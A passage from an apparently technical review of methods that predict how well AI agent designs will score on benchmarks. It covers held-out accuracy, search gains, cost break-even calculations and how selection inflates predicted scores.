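| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The random forest's strongest predictor was which test was being run, followed by the language model and the number of agents. Most configurations passed the simple instrument tests and failed several of the long workflows. The random forest had therefore mostly learned which tests are hard, which didn't help it predict results on a new test. Johnson and Abshire repeated the analysis without the tests that nearly every configuration passed, but accuracy on new tests hardly improved.

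The logistic regression's 0.54 on known tests is odd, because it also had the identity of each test, and a linear model should be able to learn that some tests are easier than others. The way Johnson and Abshire encoded or penalized the inputs may have prevented this. The comparison between known and new tests therefore relies mainly on the random forest.

The predictors had no description of a new test's task, so they had to give a configuration the same chance of passing whether the test needed one tool or ten. The result therefore shows how poorly a single overall ranking of configurations predicts success on new tests, but not how well a predictor f(A, d), which also uses a task description, would do. Johnson and Abshire propose adding information such as the tools a task requires and its expected length. With only 53 tests, though, a model would have few examples for learning how these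 properties affect success.

The data were also incomplete and inconsistent. Not every configuration ran on every test, and the prompts, models and software changed during the study. Some runs used a simulator and others used real microscopes. An incompatibility affected one of the five models in the multi-agent configurations. These problems can hide real differences between configurations or create false ones.

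Johnson and Abshire then used their analysis to select configurations for new trials. The best result came from a single agent with a heavily pruned database. But a simple single agent with no database did about as well on the 53 tests, so using the predictor brought no clear benefit there.

### Difficulty, quality and fit

The microscopy results become easier to understand if each score is split into parts. Let s_ij be the score of agent i on task j. Then

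s_ij = m + d_j + q_i + f_ij

Here m is the average score over all agents and tasks. The difficulty term d_j is the average score on task j minus m, so it is negative for a hard task. The quality term q_i is agent i's average score minus m. The fit term f_ij is the remainder, which is how much better or worse agent i does on task j than the agent's quality and the task's difficulty would suggest.

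Suppose three agents attempt three tasks, with these invented success rates in percent:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 59 | 17 | 55 |
| Agent B | 74 | 52 | 24 | 50 |
| Agent C | 77 | 39 | 19 | 45 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Agent A is the best on average, but Agent B is better on the hard task. Splitting four of the scores shows why:

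| Agent and task | Overall average | Difficulty | Quality | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 50 | +30 | +5 | +4 | 89 |
| B, easy | 50 | +30 | 0 | −6 | 74 |
| A, hard | 50 | −30 | +5 | −8 | 17 |
| B, hard | 50 | −30 | 0 | +4 | 24 |

On the hard task, B leads A by 24 − 17 = 7 points. B's fit is 12 points better, but A's quality is 5 points higher. The difficulty of −30 is the same for both agents, so it doesn't affect the lead. Only quality and fit matter when choosing between agents for a single task.

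Difficulty nevertheless accounts for 94% of the variation in these nine scores, quality for 3% and fit for 4% (rounded). The next table shows how predictors would perform if they had some of these parts exactly right and lacked the others. R² is for the nine success rates, and AUC is for the outcomes of single runs. The last column is the average success rate from following the predictor's choice on each task.

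| Parts the predictor has right | R² | AUC | Success rate of chosen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.94 | 0.77 | 50% (a random choice) |
| Quality only | 0.03 | 0.54 | 55% |
| Difficulty and quality | 0.96 | 0.78 | 55% |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.79 | 57% |

A predictor that uses only the difficulties looks excellent but cannot help to choose an agent, while one that uses only the agents' qualities picks the best agent on two of the three tasks despite very poor R² and AUC. An AUC of 0.55 on new microscopy tests could therefore come from a predictor that ranks configurations reasonably well or from one that hardly ranks them at all. To tell which, Johnson and Abshire would need to compare the predicted and actual rankings of configurations within each new test.

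The fit between configurations and tests is the hardest part to learn because it takes the most numbers to describe. With 105 configurations and 53 tests, describing the differences in test difficulty takes 52 independent numbers, the differences in configuration quality take 104, and the fit takes 104 × 52 = 5,408. The 1,949 microscopy runs average 37 per test and 19 per configuration, but only about one for every three pairings, so at least 65% of the pairings had no run.

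A predictor can estimate how well an untested pairing of design and task will work only from a general pattern, such as the one the microscopy study suggests. In that study, two-agent systems more often exceeded limits on time, model calls or tool calls, while single agents more often failed because they did not use the expected tool or sequence of steps. The better design may therefore depend on which checks a test contains. To use this pattern, a predictor would need a description of the checks and enough training tasks of each kind. A new benchmark may also have requirements that none of the training tasks had.

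Some predictors don't account for how well an agent suits a particular task. Ge and colleagues calculate the chance of success by adding the ability of the language model to the ability of the scaffold and subtracting the difficulty of the task. Their formula therefore ranks the agent with the highest total ability first on every task, even if another agent is better suited to the hard ones.

Quality is easier to learn, but it may not carry over to a new benchmark either, because an agent's average score depends on which tasks are included. If the training data contained only the easy and medium tasks, Agent A would appear to be 11 points better than Agent B, even though it is 7 points worse on the hard task. The 30 labels from M3ToolEval may have helped AgentSwift partly by showing which designs do well on that benchmark.

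### Predicting difficulty on a new benchmark

Even difficulty is hard to predict for a new benchmark. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict which items agents would find hard, without running any agents on them. They used 5,230 items from 17 agent benchmarks in areas including coding, web navigation, mathematics and cybersecurity, and took the true difficulties from the results of 497 agents.

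Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each item. They then ran smaller language models on this text and measured how uncertain the models were about each next token. A linear model used this uncertainty, along with features such as the text's structure and meaning, to predict how hard each item was relative to others from the same benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that this takes about one twenty-fifth as many tokens as running ten agents on every item.

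Predicted difficulty had a Spearman correlation with true difficulty of 0.40 for new items from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for items from a benchmark absent from training. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, these correspond to ranking about 64% and 58% of pairs of items correctly. The length of the task description alone gave correlations of 0.09 and 0.10. The method therefore found only a little information that carries over to a new benchmark. It did not have to predict how hard the new benchmark was overall, because Krsteski and Meyer measured difficulty relative to each benchmark's average.

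Krsteski and Meyer also show how AUC can exaggerate success. They assigned every item the same difficulty and predicted outcomes from the agents' abilities alone, which gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each item its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, although the predictor still could not tell easy items from hard ones within a benchmark. Using every item's fitted difficulty gave the maximum, 0.937.

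In the microscopy study, a predictor could get a high AUC mainly by learning which tests were hard. Here, the agents date from 2023 to 2026 and differ so much in ability that predicting from ability alone gives a fairly high AUC. A pooled AUC therefore reflects whichever part of the score varies most in the test data, which may not be the part the predictor is meant to predict.

Ge and colleagues had some success on new benchmarks within a single field, coding. Their predictor, which also uses information such as the reference solution and the test cases, beat a simple baseline on two held-out benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO. As in their other tests, the agents' language models and scaffolds all appeared in the training data, so only the benchmarks were new.

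### The results side by side

In the table below, the graph predictors' figures for familiar tasks come from the same subsets as the test data where possible. "Simple guess" means always predicting the more common outcome for accuracy, predicting the mean for R², and ranking at random for the correlations and AUC. For item difficulty, it means predicting from the length of the task description.

| Predictor and source | Held back for testing | Measure | Familiar tasks | Held-out result | Simple guess |
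|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, Li and colleagues | One benchmark, except for 30 labels | R² | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Value model, Li and colleagues | One benchmark, except for 30 labels | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Graph networks, Zhang and colleagues | Task domain | Accuracy | 83% | 33–65%, average 47% | 58–63% |
| Graph networks, Zhang and colleagues | Generating system | Accuracy | 78% | 48–68%, average 58% | 57–61% |
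| Agentic Predictor, Trirat and colleagues | Task domain | Accuracy | 84.4% | 58.3% | 58–63% |
| Agentic Predictor, Trirat and colleagues | Generating system (G-Designer) | Accuracy | 75.6% | 62.1% | 55–59% |
| Agentic Predictor, Trirat and colleagues | Generating system (AFlow) | Accuracy | 84.4% | 62.9% | 58–63% |
| GLOW, Guan and colleagues | Random pairs only | Accuracy | 79.4% | no test | – |
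| Random forest, Johnson and Abshire | Tests within one benchmark | AUC | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Item difficulty, Krsteski and Meyer | One benchmark at a time | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The rows use different measures, so each is best compared with its own result on familiar tasks and its own simple guess. The evidence is also limited, despite the number of rows. AgentSwift's result comes from one new benchmark, and the graph predictors' results come from three domains. Only Krsteski and Meyer tested many benchmarks, but they predicted how difficult items are, which does not help in choosing an agent.

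### Search results on unseen tasks

Some researchers instead judge a predictor by the results of a search that uses it. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) presents ForeAgent, an agent for machine-learning problems that replaces some resource-intensive program runs with a language model's predictions. ForeAgent was tested on five scientific tasks from the benchmark MLE-bench, two of which the paper describes as unseen.

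ForeAgent was on average six times faster than AIDE, an agent that doesn't use these predictions, and explored 3.2 times as many candidates. The share of human competitors it beat was also 6% higher. These results are encouraging, but two unseen tasks are a small sample, and the gain could come from examining more candidates as well as from accurate predictions. ForeAgent predicts how well candidate solutions will work, which is a different problem from predicting an agent's score from its design.

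In a more direct test, Trirat and colleagues used a predictor trained on MMLU to guide workflow searches for two other question-answering benchmarks, DROP and HotpotQA. On DROP, the resulting workflow scored 86.3%, compared with 80.4% when random numbers guided the search and 84.3% when the search ran the candidate workflows. On HotpotQA, the workflow found with the predictor scored 13.4%, compared with 16.9% for random guidance and 69.9% for running the candidates.

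Trirat and colleagues call the HotpotQA result "broadly comparable" to the baselines, but it is comparable only to the searches that also ran no candidate workflows. The predictor thus gave useful guidance on one unseen benchmark but not on the other, although both test question answering. Running the chosen workflow on a few dozen HotpotQA questions would have revealed the low score.

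## Does an imperfect predictor still find better agents, and what does it save?

A search over agent designs can tolerate a good deal of prediction error, because it only has to pick better candidates more often than chance and can run the final agent to check its score. It is less certain that a predictor saves money, because its training labels also come from real runs.

### One round of AgentSwift's search

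AgentSwift uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of candidates and uses the results so far to choose which branch to extend. Each node is an agent design with a measured score. The search starts from published agents that Li and colleagues adapted from AgentSquare's code.

A round begins with the random choice of a parent. With n agents to choose from, the chance of choosing agent i is

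P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(αc_i) / Σ_j exp(αc_j)

c_i = (1 − β)s_i + βu_i

Here s_i is the agent's measured score and u_i is the absolute difference between its predicted and measured scores. The constant λ sets how much of the choice is purely random, α sets how strongly the rest favours agents with a high c, and β sets the weight of u_i.

The term u_i, which Li and colleagues call the "uncertainty", is the predictor's error on an agent that has already run, so it can't be calculated beforehand. It only sends the search back to designs that the predictor misjudged. The Gaussian process that chose the training data, by contrast, does give an uncertainty for designs that have not run. The invented example below uses λ = 0.2, α = 10 and β = 0.3.

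| Agent | Measured score | Gap | Chance of selection | Chance if all gaps were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.02 | 44% | 53% |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.20 | 39% | 29% |
| R | 0.50 | 0.05 | 17% | 18% |

Agent Q gets the same boost whether the predictor gave it 0.40 or 0.80. It is worth developing if it beat a prediction of 0.40, but there is less reason to return to it if it fell short of 0.80.

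Suppose the search selects Q. It then applies three operations:

1. **Recombination.** A language model replaces one part of Q (the workflow, memory, tool use or planning) with an existing alternative. It might swap in a different memory component, for example.
2. **Mutation.** A language model writes a new version of one part, such as a planning prompt, using the task description and the results of earlier agents.
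3. **Refinement.** A language model looks at cases where the agent failed and adjusts one part, perhaps by editing a prompt, changing a temperature or adding a check.

Each operation produces a small batch of candidates. The value model predicts each candidate's score, and the candidate with the highest prediction goes on to the next operation. After refinement, the search runs the top candidate on the benchmark and adds its score and its gap to the records. With batches of five, a round takes 15 predictions and one benchmark run.

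The gap does not affect the ranking of the 15 candidates, since none of them has run. The published algorithm also trains the value model only once, before the first round, so the scores the search collects influence which parents it chooses later but do not correct the predictor.

### How much a rough ranking helps

A simple model shows what a predictor adds to each choice. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with them. The candidate with the highest prediction will then beat the average candidate by

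ρ × σ × e_N

on average, where e_N is the expected value of the best of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

With five candidates, the value model's correlation of 0.90 on familiar benchmarks gives a gain of 1.05σ, about the same as the 1.03σ from running four candidates and keeping the best. Its correlation of 0.45 on M3ToolEval gives a gain of 0.52σ, a little less than running two candidates and keeping the better one. If σ is 0.05, the value model's gains are about 5 percentage points on familiar benchmarks and 2.6 on M3ToolEval.

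Even the weaker predictor is useful once built, because one real run with it is nearly as useful as two without it. The figures may overstate this benefit, because the predictor may rank variants of one parent less accurately than the varied designs in its test set.

### Search results with 60 evaluated agents

Li and colleagues let each search method evaluate at most 60 agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. By that limit, the rival methods, AgentSquare and three that search over workflows (AFlow, ADAS and MaAS), had stopped improving.

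| Benchmark | AgentSwift | Best rival | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.806 | AgentSquare, 0.701 | 10.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.509 | AgentSquare, 0.475 | 3.4 |
| MATH | 0.628 | MaAS, 0.597 | 3.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.562 | AgentSquare, 0.520 | 4.2 |
| M3ToolEval | 0.634 | AgentSquare, 0.561 | 7.3 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 0.573 | AgentSquare, 0.553 | 2.0 |
| PDDL (strategy games) | 0.614 | AgentSquare, 0.577 | 3.7 |

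AgentSwift found the best agent on every benchmark. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 8.34% relative to the best rival's score. In percentage points, the average gain is 4.9.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from the predictor, because AgentSwift also searches a larger design space. AFlow and ADAS change the workflow but cannot easily add memory, planning or tool-use components, while AgentSquare combines such components inside a fixed loop. A method that can change both the workflow and the components may find better agents even with a mediocre predictor. AgentSquare also has its own predictor, so comparing AgentSwift with it does not test search with a predictor against search without one.

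The results with one operation removed suggest that the way AgentSwift generates candidates matters a lot.

| Version | ALFWorld | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentSwift | 0.806 | 0.628 |
| Without recombination | 0.739 | 0.588 |
| Without mutation | 0.761 | 0.562 |
| Without refinement | 0.776 | 0.621 |

On ALFWorld, all three reduced versions still beat AgentSquare's 0.701. On MATH, removing mutation lowered the search's score by 6.6 points, to below that of MaAS. The value model was the same throughout, so its usefulness depends on having good candidates to score.

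A more direct test kept AgentSwift's search on ALFWorld and changed only how it judged candidates. The search improved fastest with the value model, more slowly with predictions from GPT-4o, and slowest when it ran every candidate. Running every candidate used much of the budget on poor agents. With batches of five, for instance, 60 runs would cover only four rounds, while the value model would allow 60. This is the best evidence that the predictor itself helps, but it comes from one benchmark, and Li and colleagues present only curves, without final scores.

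The budget comparison may also favour AgentSwift, because Li and colleagues do not say whether the 220 labels count towards the 60 evaluations. If the labels were extra, AgentSwift had about 91 real runs per benchmark (with the 220 split across all seven) or 280 (with 220 for each), while its rivals had 60. The rivals had levelled off by then, so more runs might not have helped them much. The best of the labelled agents would still have been a useful baseline, because those agents had already run and one of them might have scored well without any further search.

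### Searches that rely on predictions alone

AgentSwift checks one design per round with a real run. Zhang and colleagues tested a search without such checks. They took AFlow, which normally runs each workflow and uses its score as the reward that guides the next change, and replaced that score with a graph network's prediction. They then measured the success rate of the resulting workflows on test items.

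| Benchmark | Score, real runs | Score, predictions | Search time, real runs | Search time, predictions | Search cost, real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.92 | 0.89 | 728 s | 23 s | $0.13 |
| MMLU | 0.73 | 0.55 | 3,073 s | 15 s | $6.23 |
| MBPP | 0.67 | 0.56 | 3,180 s | 18 s | $0.48 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.67 | 2,327 s | 19 s | $2.28 |

Using the graph network's predictions instead of real rewards made the search about 125 times faster on average and lowered the score by about 0.1. A search with random rewards scored about 0.56, which was 0.11 lower still, so the predictions gave roughly half of the improvement that real rewards would have given over random ones. The loss was small on HumanEval but 18 points on MMLU, which is a lot to lose to save $6.22 and 51 minutes.

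The speed-up also leaves out the work of producing the training labels. FLORA-Bench's workflows came from real searches on these same benchmarks, so the slow searches had already been run. If the MMLU predictor was trained on the AFlow subset, labeling its training data took about 1.4 million model calls (72,000 pairs, three runs each, an average of 6.6 calls per run). At an assumed $0.0002 per call, that is about $280, or the cost of 46 ordinary MMLU searches at $6.23 each.

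Trirat and colleagues repeated the experiment with Agentic Predictor and more benchmarks. The scores are the percentages that the selected workflows achieved on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Real runs | Agentic Predictor | Graph network (GCN) | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.4 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 92.7 | 86.2 | 75.2 |
| MBPP | 73.2 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | 97.2 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 76.3 |
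| MMLU | 83.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| DROP | 84.3 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| HotpotQA | 69.9 | 13.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Average | 84.2 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 62.6 |

The search with real runs averaged 84.2% and cost $39.83, probably per benchmark, since the figure is listed among the averages. The search with Agentic Predictor averaged 74.4%, nearly ten points lower, but HotpotQA accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference. The predictor had no training data from HotpotQA or DROP. On the five benchmarks that did supply training data, its search averaged 84.3%, against 87.1% for real runs and 68.1% for random rewards, so it achieved about 85% of the improvement that real runs gave over random rewards.

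That is a strong result, but random rewards are a weak baseline. A search guided by random numbers changes the workflow whether or not the changes help, so it may end with a worse workflow than it started with. Neither group's comparison includes the simple starting workflow, so beating random rewards does not prove that the search improved on it.

Trirat and colleagues list the predictor's search cost as zero because it makes no model calls to test a workflow. For every method, they leave out the cost of writing each new workflow, about half a cent to one cent per round. Training the predictor takes about 1.2 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or $2.40 at their price of $2 an hour. They calculate that this pays for itself after 110 to 120 predictions, but they compare it with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for predictions at 2.1 cents each, and they leave out the cost of the labels.

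A search that takes little compute can still select an agent that takes a lot to run. The workflow that Agentic Predictor selected for MMLU generates five answers to every question, chooses among them, reviews the choice and revises the result, which takes eight or nine model calls. The search's reward counts only success, so it doesn't discourage extra calls. The same is true of a search with real runs, unless its reward also includes the cost of running the agent.

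### Judging programs before running them

The saving can be larger when each run takes hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, testing one machine-learning program takes up to nine hours. The predictor is a general-purpose language model. It receives the task, a written report on the data and two candidate programs, then predicts which program will score higher and gives its confidence in that prediction.

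The test used 18,438 pairs of programs from 26 tasks.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Running both and comparing validation scores | 72.2% |

Running two programs doesn't always show which is better. An agent sees only a validation score, calculated on data it has set aside, and the program that scores higher on that data sometimes does worse on the hidden test data. The best language model predicted the better program 61.5% of the time, about halfway between the accuracy of guessing and that of real runs. The dataset excludes ambiguous pairs, so accuracy on all pairs would probably be lower.

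The written report on the data made DeepSeek's predictions more accurate. In a smaller test, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with only the task and code, 59.0% with raw statistics added and 61.3% with the full report. In one case, it preferred a fairly simple model to a complex neural network because the report showed only about 5,500 training examples. Human judges wrongly chose the complex network.

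ForeAgent uses these predictions to choose which program to run. In each round it writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs, accepts only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, and runs the winner. This can work even with modest accuracy. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, 61.5% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, so by the formula for choosing among candidates, picking from ten gains 1.54 × 0.35 = 0.54σ. Validation scores are 72.2% accurate, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, so running three programs and keeping the one with the best validation score would also gain 0.85 × 0.64 = 0.54σ. A few seconds of prediction may thus improve the result as much as two extra runs of several hours each.

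This is consistent with ForeAgent being six times as fast as AIDE, the agent it is based on. The table shows the share of human competitors that each agent beat, averaged over three runs with a 12-hour limit.

| Task | Status | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of Covid vaccine RNA | Seen | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Icebergs in radar images | Seen | 0.475 | 0.531 |
| Ventilator pressure | Seen | 0.308 | 0.295 |
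| Cacti in aerial images | Unseen | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| Cancer in tissue images | Unseen | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Average | | 0.695 | 0.739 |

The published 6% improvement is relative and amounts to 4.4 points. Four-fifths of it came from the cactus task, where AIDE's results had a standard deviation of 0.157 between runs. On the other unseen task, AIDE was already close to the maximum, so there was little room to improve. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in speed than for better final solutions.

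"Unseen" also has a weaker meaning here than for a trained predictor. The language model was not fitted to the 26 tasks in the first test, so it had no labels from the seen tasks. All the tasks come from public Kaggle competitions, and the model's original training data may have included material about any of them.

A version of ForeAgent that ran the best two candidates in each round instead of just the best one averaged 0.642, below AIDE. The paper's explanation is that more runs exposed the search to more misleading validation scores. With five tasks and three runs of each, chance could also have played a large part.

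### When does a trained predictor pay for itself?

A language model that predicts from a prompt needs few or no labels, so it saves money as soon as a prediction replaces a run. A trained predictor has to recover the cost of its labels first. Let

- L be the number of labels and c the cost of one label, which is also the cost of one evaluation;
- T be the cost of training;
- F be the number of finalists that each predictor-guided search runs;
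- K be the number of agents that an ordinary search runs to find an equally good design;
- S be the number of searches.

Ignoring the small cost of the predictions, the predictor route costs Lc + T + SFc and the ordinary route costs SKc. The predictor saves money when

S × (K − F) > L + T/c

The left side is the number of evaluations avoided. The right side is the initial cost, expressed in evaluations.

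Li and colleagues cite a cost of $60 per ALFWorld evaluation, so 220 labels cost $13,200. Suppose training the predictor costs another $60, enough for 30 hours on an A100 at $2 an hour. If an ordinary search evaluates 60 agents, and a search with the predictor reaches the same quality after evaluating ten finalists, the predictor saves 50 evaluations per search.

| Approach | One search | Ten searches |
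|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| Predictor, same 220 labels for every search | $13,860 | $19,260 |
| Predictor, 30 extra labels and new training for each new benchmark | $13,860 | $36,000 |
| Predictor, 220 new labels and new training for each benchmark | $13,860 | $138,600 |

For a single search, the predictor requires almost four times as many evaluations as it replaces. The labels alone take 220 evaluations, compared with the 60 that the predictor replaces, and the finalists add more. If the same labels serve every search, the predictor starts to save evaluations overall during the fifth search, and after ten searches it has saved nearly half of them.

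The predictor should be compared with the cheapest ordinary search that finds an equally good agent. Comparing it with the cost of running every candidate makes it look much better. Sixty rounds of AgentSwift with batches of five would generate 900 candidates, and running them all would cost $54,000, while the labels, training and 60 real runs would cost $16,860. But a team would not have to run all 900, since the rival methods levelled off within 60 evaluations. If no ordinary search can find an equally good agent, the team has to decide how much the improvement from using the predictor is worth.

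A team can reuse a predictor only if its accuracy carries over to the next search. Teams usually search again because they have a new task, a new model or new tools, and any of these can make the old labels less informative. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a separate graph network for each language model.

In the third row of the table, the benchmark is new each time, so the cost includes the 30 extra labels that AgentSwift used to adapt to M3ToolEval. The saving disappears, even though assuming ten finalists favors the predictor, since each choice after those 30 labels would gain only half as much as on a familiar benchmark. If the nine later searches needed 20 finalists each, the predictor would cost $5,400 more than ordinary search.

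For one search on a new benchmark, a prompted model is therefore the better starting point. GPT-4o, when given examples, reached a correlation of 0.77 on familiar benchmarks. That gives a gain of 0.90σ when choosing from five candidates, compared with 1.05σ for the trained model. If σ is 0.05, the difference is less than one percentage point per choice. These differences can add up over many rounds, but the total has to be worth the $13,200 cost of the trained model's labels.

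A trained predictor may still be worthwhile for a team that is short of time. Many of the runs that produce its training data can happen in parallel before the search begins, whereas each round of a search must wait for the previous round's result. If one evaluation takes an hour, 60 successive rounds take two and a half days. If a predictor is used to narrow the search to ten finalists, evaluating them takes ten hours, or one hour if they run in parallel.

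Searching with a cheaper language model saves money with or without a predictor, because both labels and ordinary evaluations cost less. The predictor still needs about as many searches to break even, but the amount saved or lost is smaller. Li and colleagues searched with GPT-4o-mini, then moved the finished designs to other models without searching again. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3, AgentSwift's design scored 0.843 and AgentSquare's scored 0.769, so AgentSwift kept most of its lead.

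## How can a cheap prediction mislead?

A team that relies on the predicted score of its chosen agent will usually think the agent is better than it is, even if the predictor's errors average zero over all the candidates. The team can learn the real score by running the agent on the benchmark.

### Why the chosen agent disappoints

Suppose a predictor scores ten invented designs.

| Design | True score | Error | Predicted score |
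|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.62 | +0.10 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.61 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| F | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.51 |
| G | 0.58 | +0.06 | 0.64 |
| H | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| I | 0.54 | +0.04 | 0.58 |
| J | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

The errors add up to zero, and the predictions correlate with the true scores at 0.65. A search that selects the design with the highest predicted score picks D, which has a fairly good true score and the largest positive error. The team expects 0.72 and gets 0.62, but A would have scored 0.68.

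*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Choosing the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated. The effect shrinks only slowly as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives simulated results for three options. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but it is still too high by an average of 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.

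The same reasoning applies to an agent search. By the earlier formula for choosing among candidates, the chosen candidate's true score is on average ρσe_N above the mean, where e_N is 1.54 for ten candidates. If each prediction is the true score plus an independent random error, the chosen candidate's predicted score is on average σe_N / ρ above the mean, so it is too high by an average of σe_N(1/ρ − ρ).

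The table uses ten candidates with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. It also uses AgentSwift's correlations, which are 0.90 on familiar benchmarks and 0.45 on M3ToolEval.

| | Correlation 0.90 | Correlation 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, true score | 0.677 (mean + 1.54σ) | 0.677 (mean + 1.54σ) |
| Chosen candidate, true score | 0.669 (mean + 1.39σ) | 0.635 (mean + 0.69σ) |
| Chosen candidate, predicted score | 0.685 (mean + 1.71σ) | 0.771 (mean + 3.42σ) |
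| Overstatement | 1.6 points | 13.6 points |

Even with the weaker predictor, the chosen agent is 3.5 points better than average, so the predictor is still useful for choosing an agent. But the chosen agent's predicted score is unreliable, and the gap between its predicted and actual scores grows with more candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.45, the chosen agent is 7.3 points better than average, but its predicted score is 29 points too high.

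Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Here, the adjustment multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by ρ². For the weaker predictor, this reduces 3.42σ to 0.69σ, which is the chosen agent's true advantage. Training on squared error has a similar effect, because predictions closer to the mean have a lower expected error when the inputs give little information about the score.

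But a model learns from its training data how far to pull its predictions toward the mean, and a search may need a stronger pull. AgentSwift's labelled designs had scores with a standard deviation of about 0.18, and its value model had an R² of 0.83. Suppose the pull is right for those designs, and the model then scores ten variants of one parent, whose true scores have the same mean as the labelled designs but a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the model's errors on the variants are independent and as large as on the labelled designs, the top prediction will be about 0.12 above the mean, but that variant's true score will be only about 0.04 above it. The overstatement would be smaller if the model made similar errors on similar designs.

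Selection error also affects scores from real runs on too few items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied programs that rewrite their own prompts and keep the versions that score best. They ran one of these, the prompt optimizer GEPA, with 16 validation items and compared its gain in validation score with its gain on 600 items it never used.

| Task | Gain on 16 validation items | Gain on 600 unused items |
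|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. More items reduce the noise in a measurement, but a predictor's error is harder to reduce, because running the predictor again on the same design and task gives much the same error.

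### How a search exploits a predictor

Besides making random errors, a predictor can consistently overrate a whole class of designs. A search that keeps the designs with the highest predicted scores will then move towards that class.

Suppose an agent's true score is 0.50 plus 0.03 for each model call, up to five calls, after which further calls add nothing. A predictor trained on workflows of one to five calls may add 0.03 for every call. Its predictions will be exact for the training data and for held-out workflows of the same size. A search that can add calls will then find a twelve-call workflow with a predicted score of 0.86 and a true score of 0.65. Repeating the search would produce the same error, and generating more candidates would make it worse.

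*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings, provides an example from outside agent design. A learned predictor estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while a full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. The predictor was trained only on simulations that finished properly, so it often gives high scores to unusual wings for which the simulation fails.

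Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one optimizer, each allowed 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations. The table shows the share of simulations that returned a valid score at three levels of load on the wing.

| How the search used simulation results | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (it simulated the 32 designs with the highest predictions) | 0% | 26% | 37% |
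| To choose among designs it had already generated | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| To choose designs and to generate new ones | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Choosing more carefully from the old candidates hardly helped because most of them shared the same weakness, so the search had to generate different wings. The versions also spread their predictions differently over the search, so the comparison is between whole strategies. A separate model for predicting failures was also an unreliable safeguard. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data but 0.41 to 0.75 on designs the optimizers proposed.

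In searches for neural-network structures, a predictor's general accuracy figure reveals little about this danger. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) uses a collection of 15,625 networks whose real accuracies are all known. A predictor's R² was almost useless for telling how far its chosen network would fall short of the best one. With a tolerance of two accuracy points, a linear predictor's choices failed 95% of the time with 100 candidates and every time with 1,000, although its training data were representative. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) also reports that a predictor can rank networks well overall without selecting better ones.

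*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) covers a related case, in which a network's score after one round of training (the early score) is used to predict its score after 20 (the final score). In one setting, the two scores had almost no correlation, and brute-force search had the highest average early score of five methods but the lowest average final score. One of the five had to come last, so that result is weak evidence by itself, but the high early score was clearly uninformative. In another setting, where the correlation was 0.76, the methods' early and final scores nearly matched.

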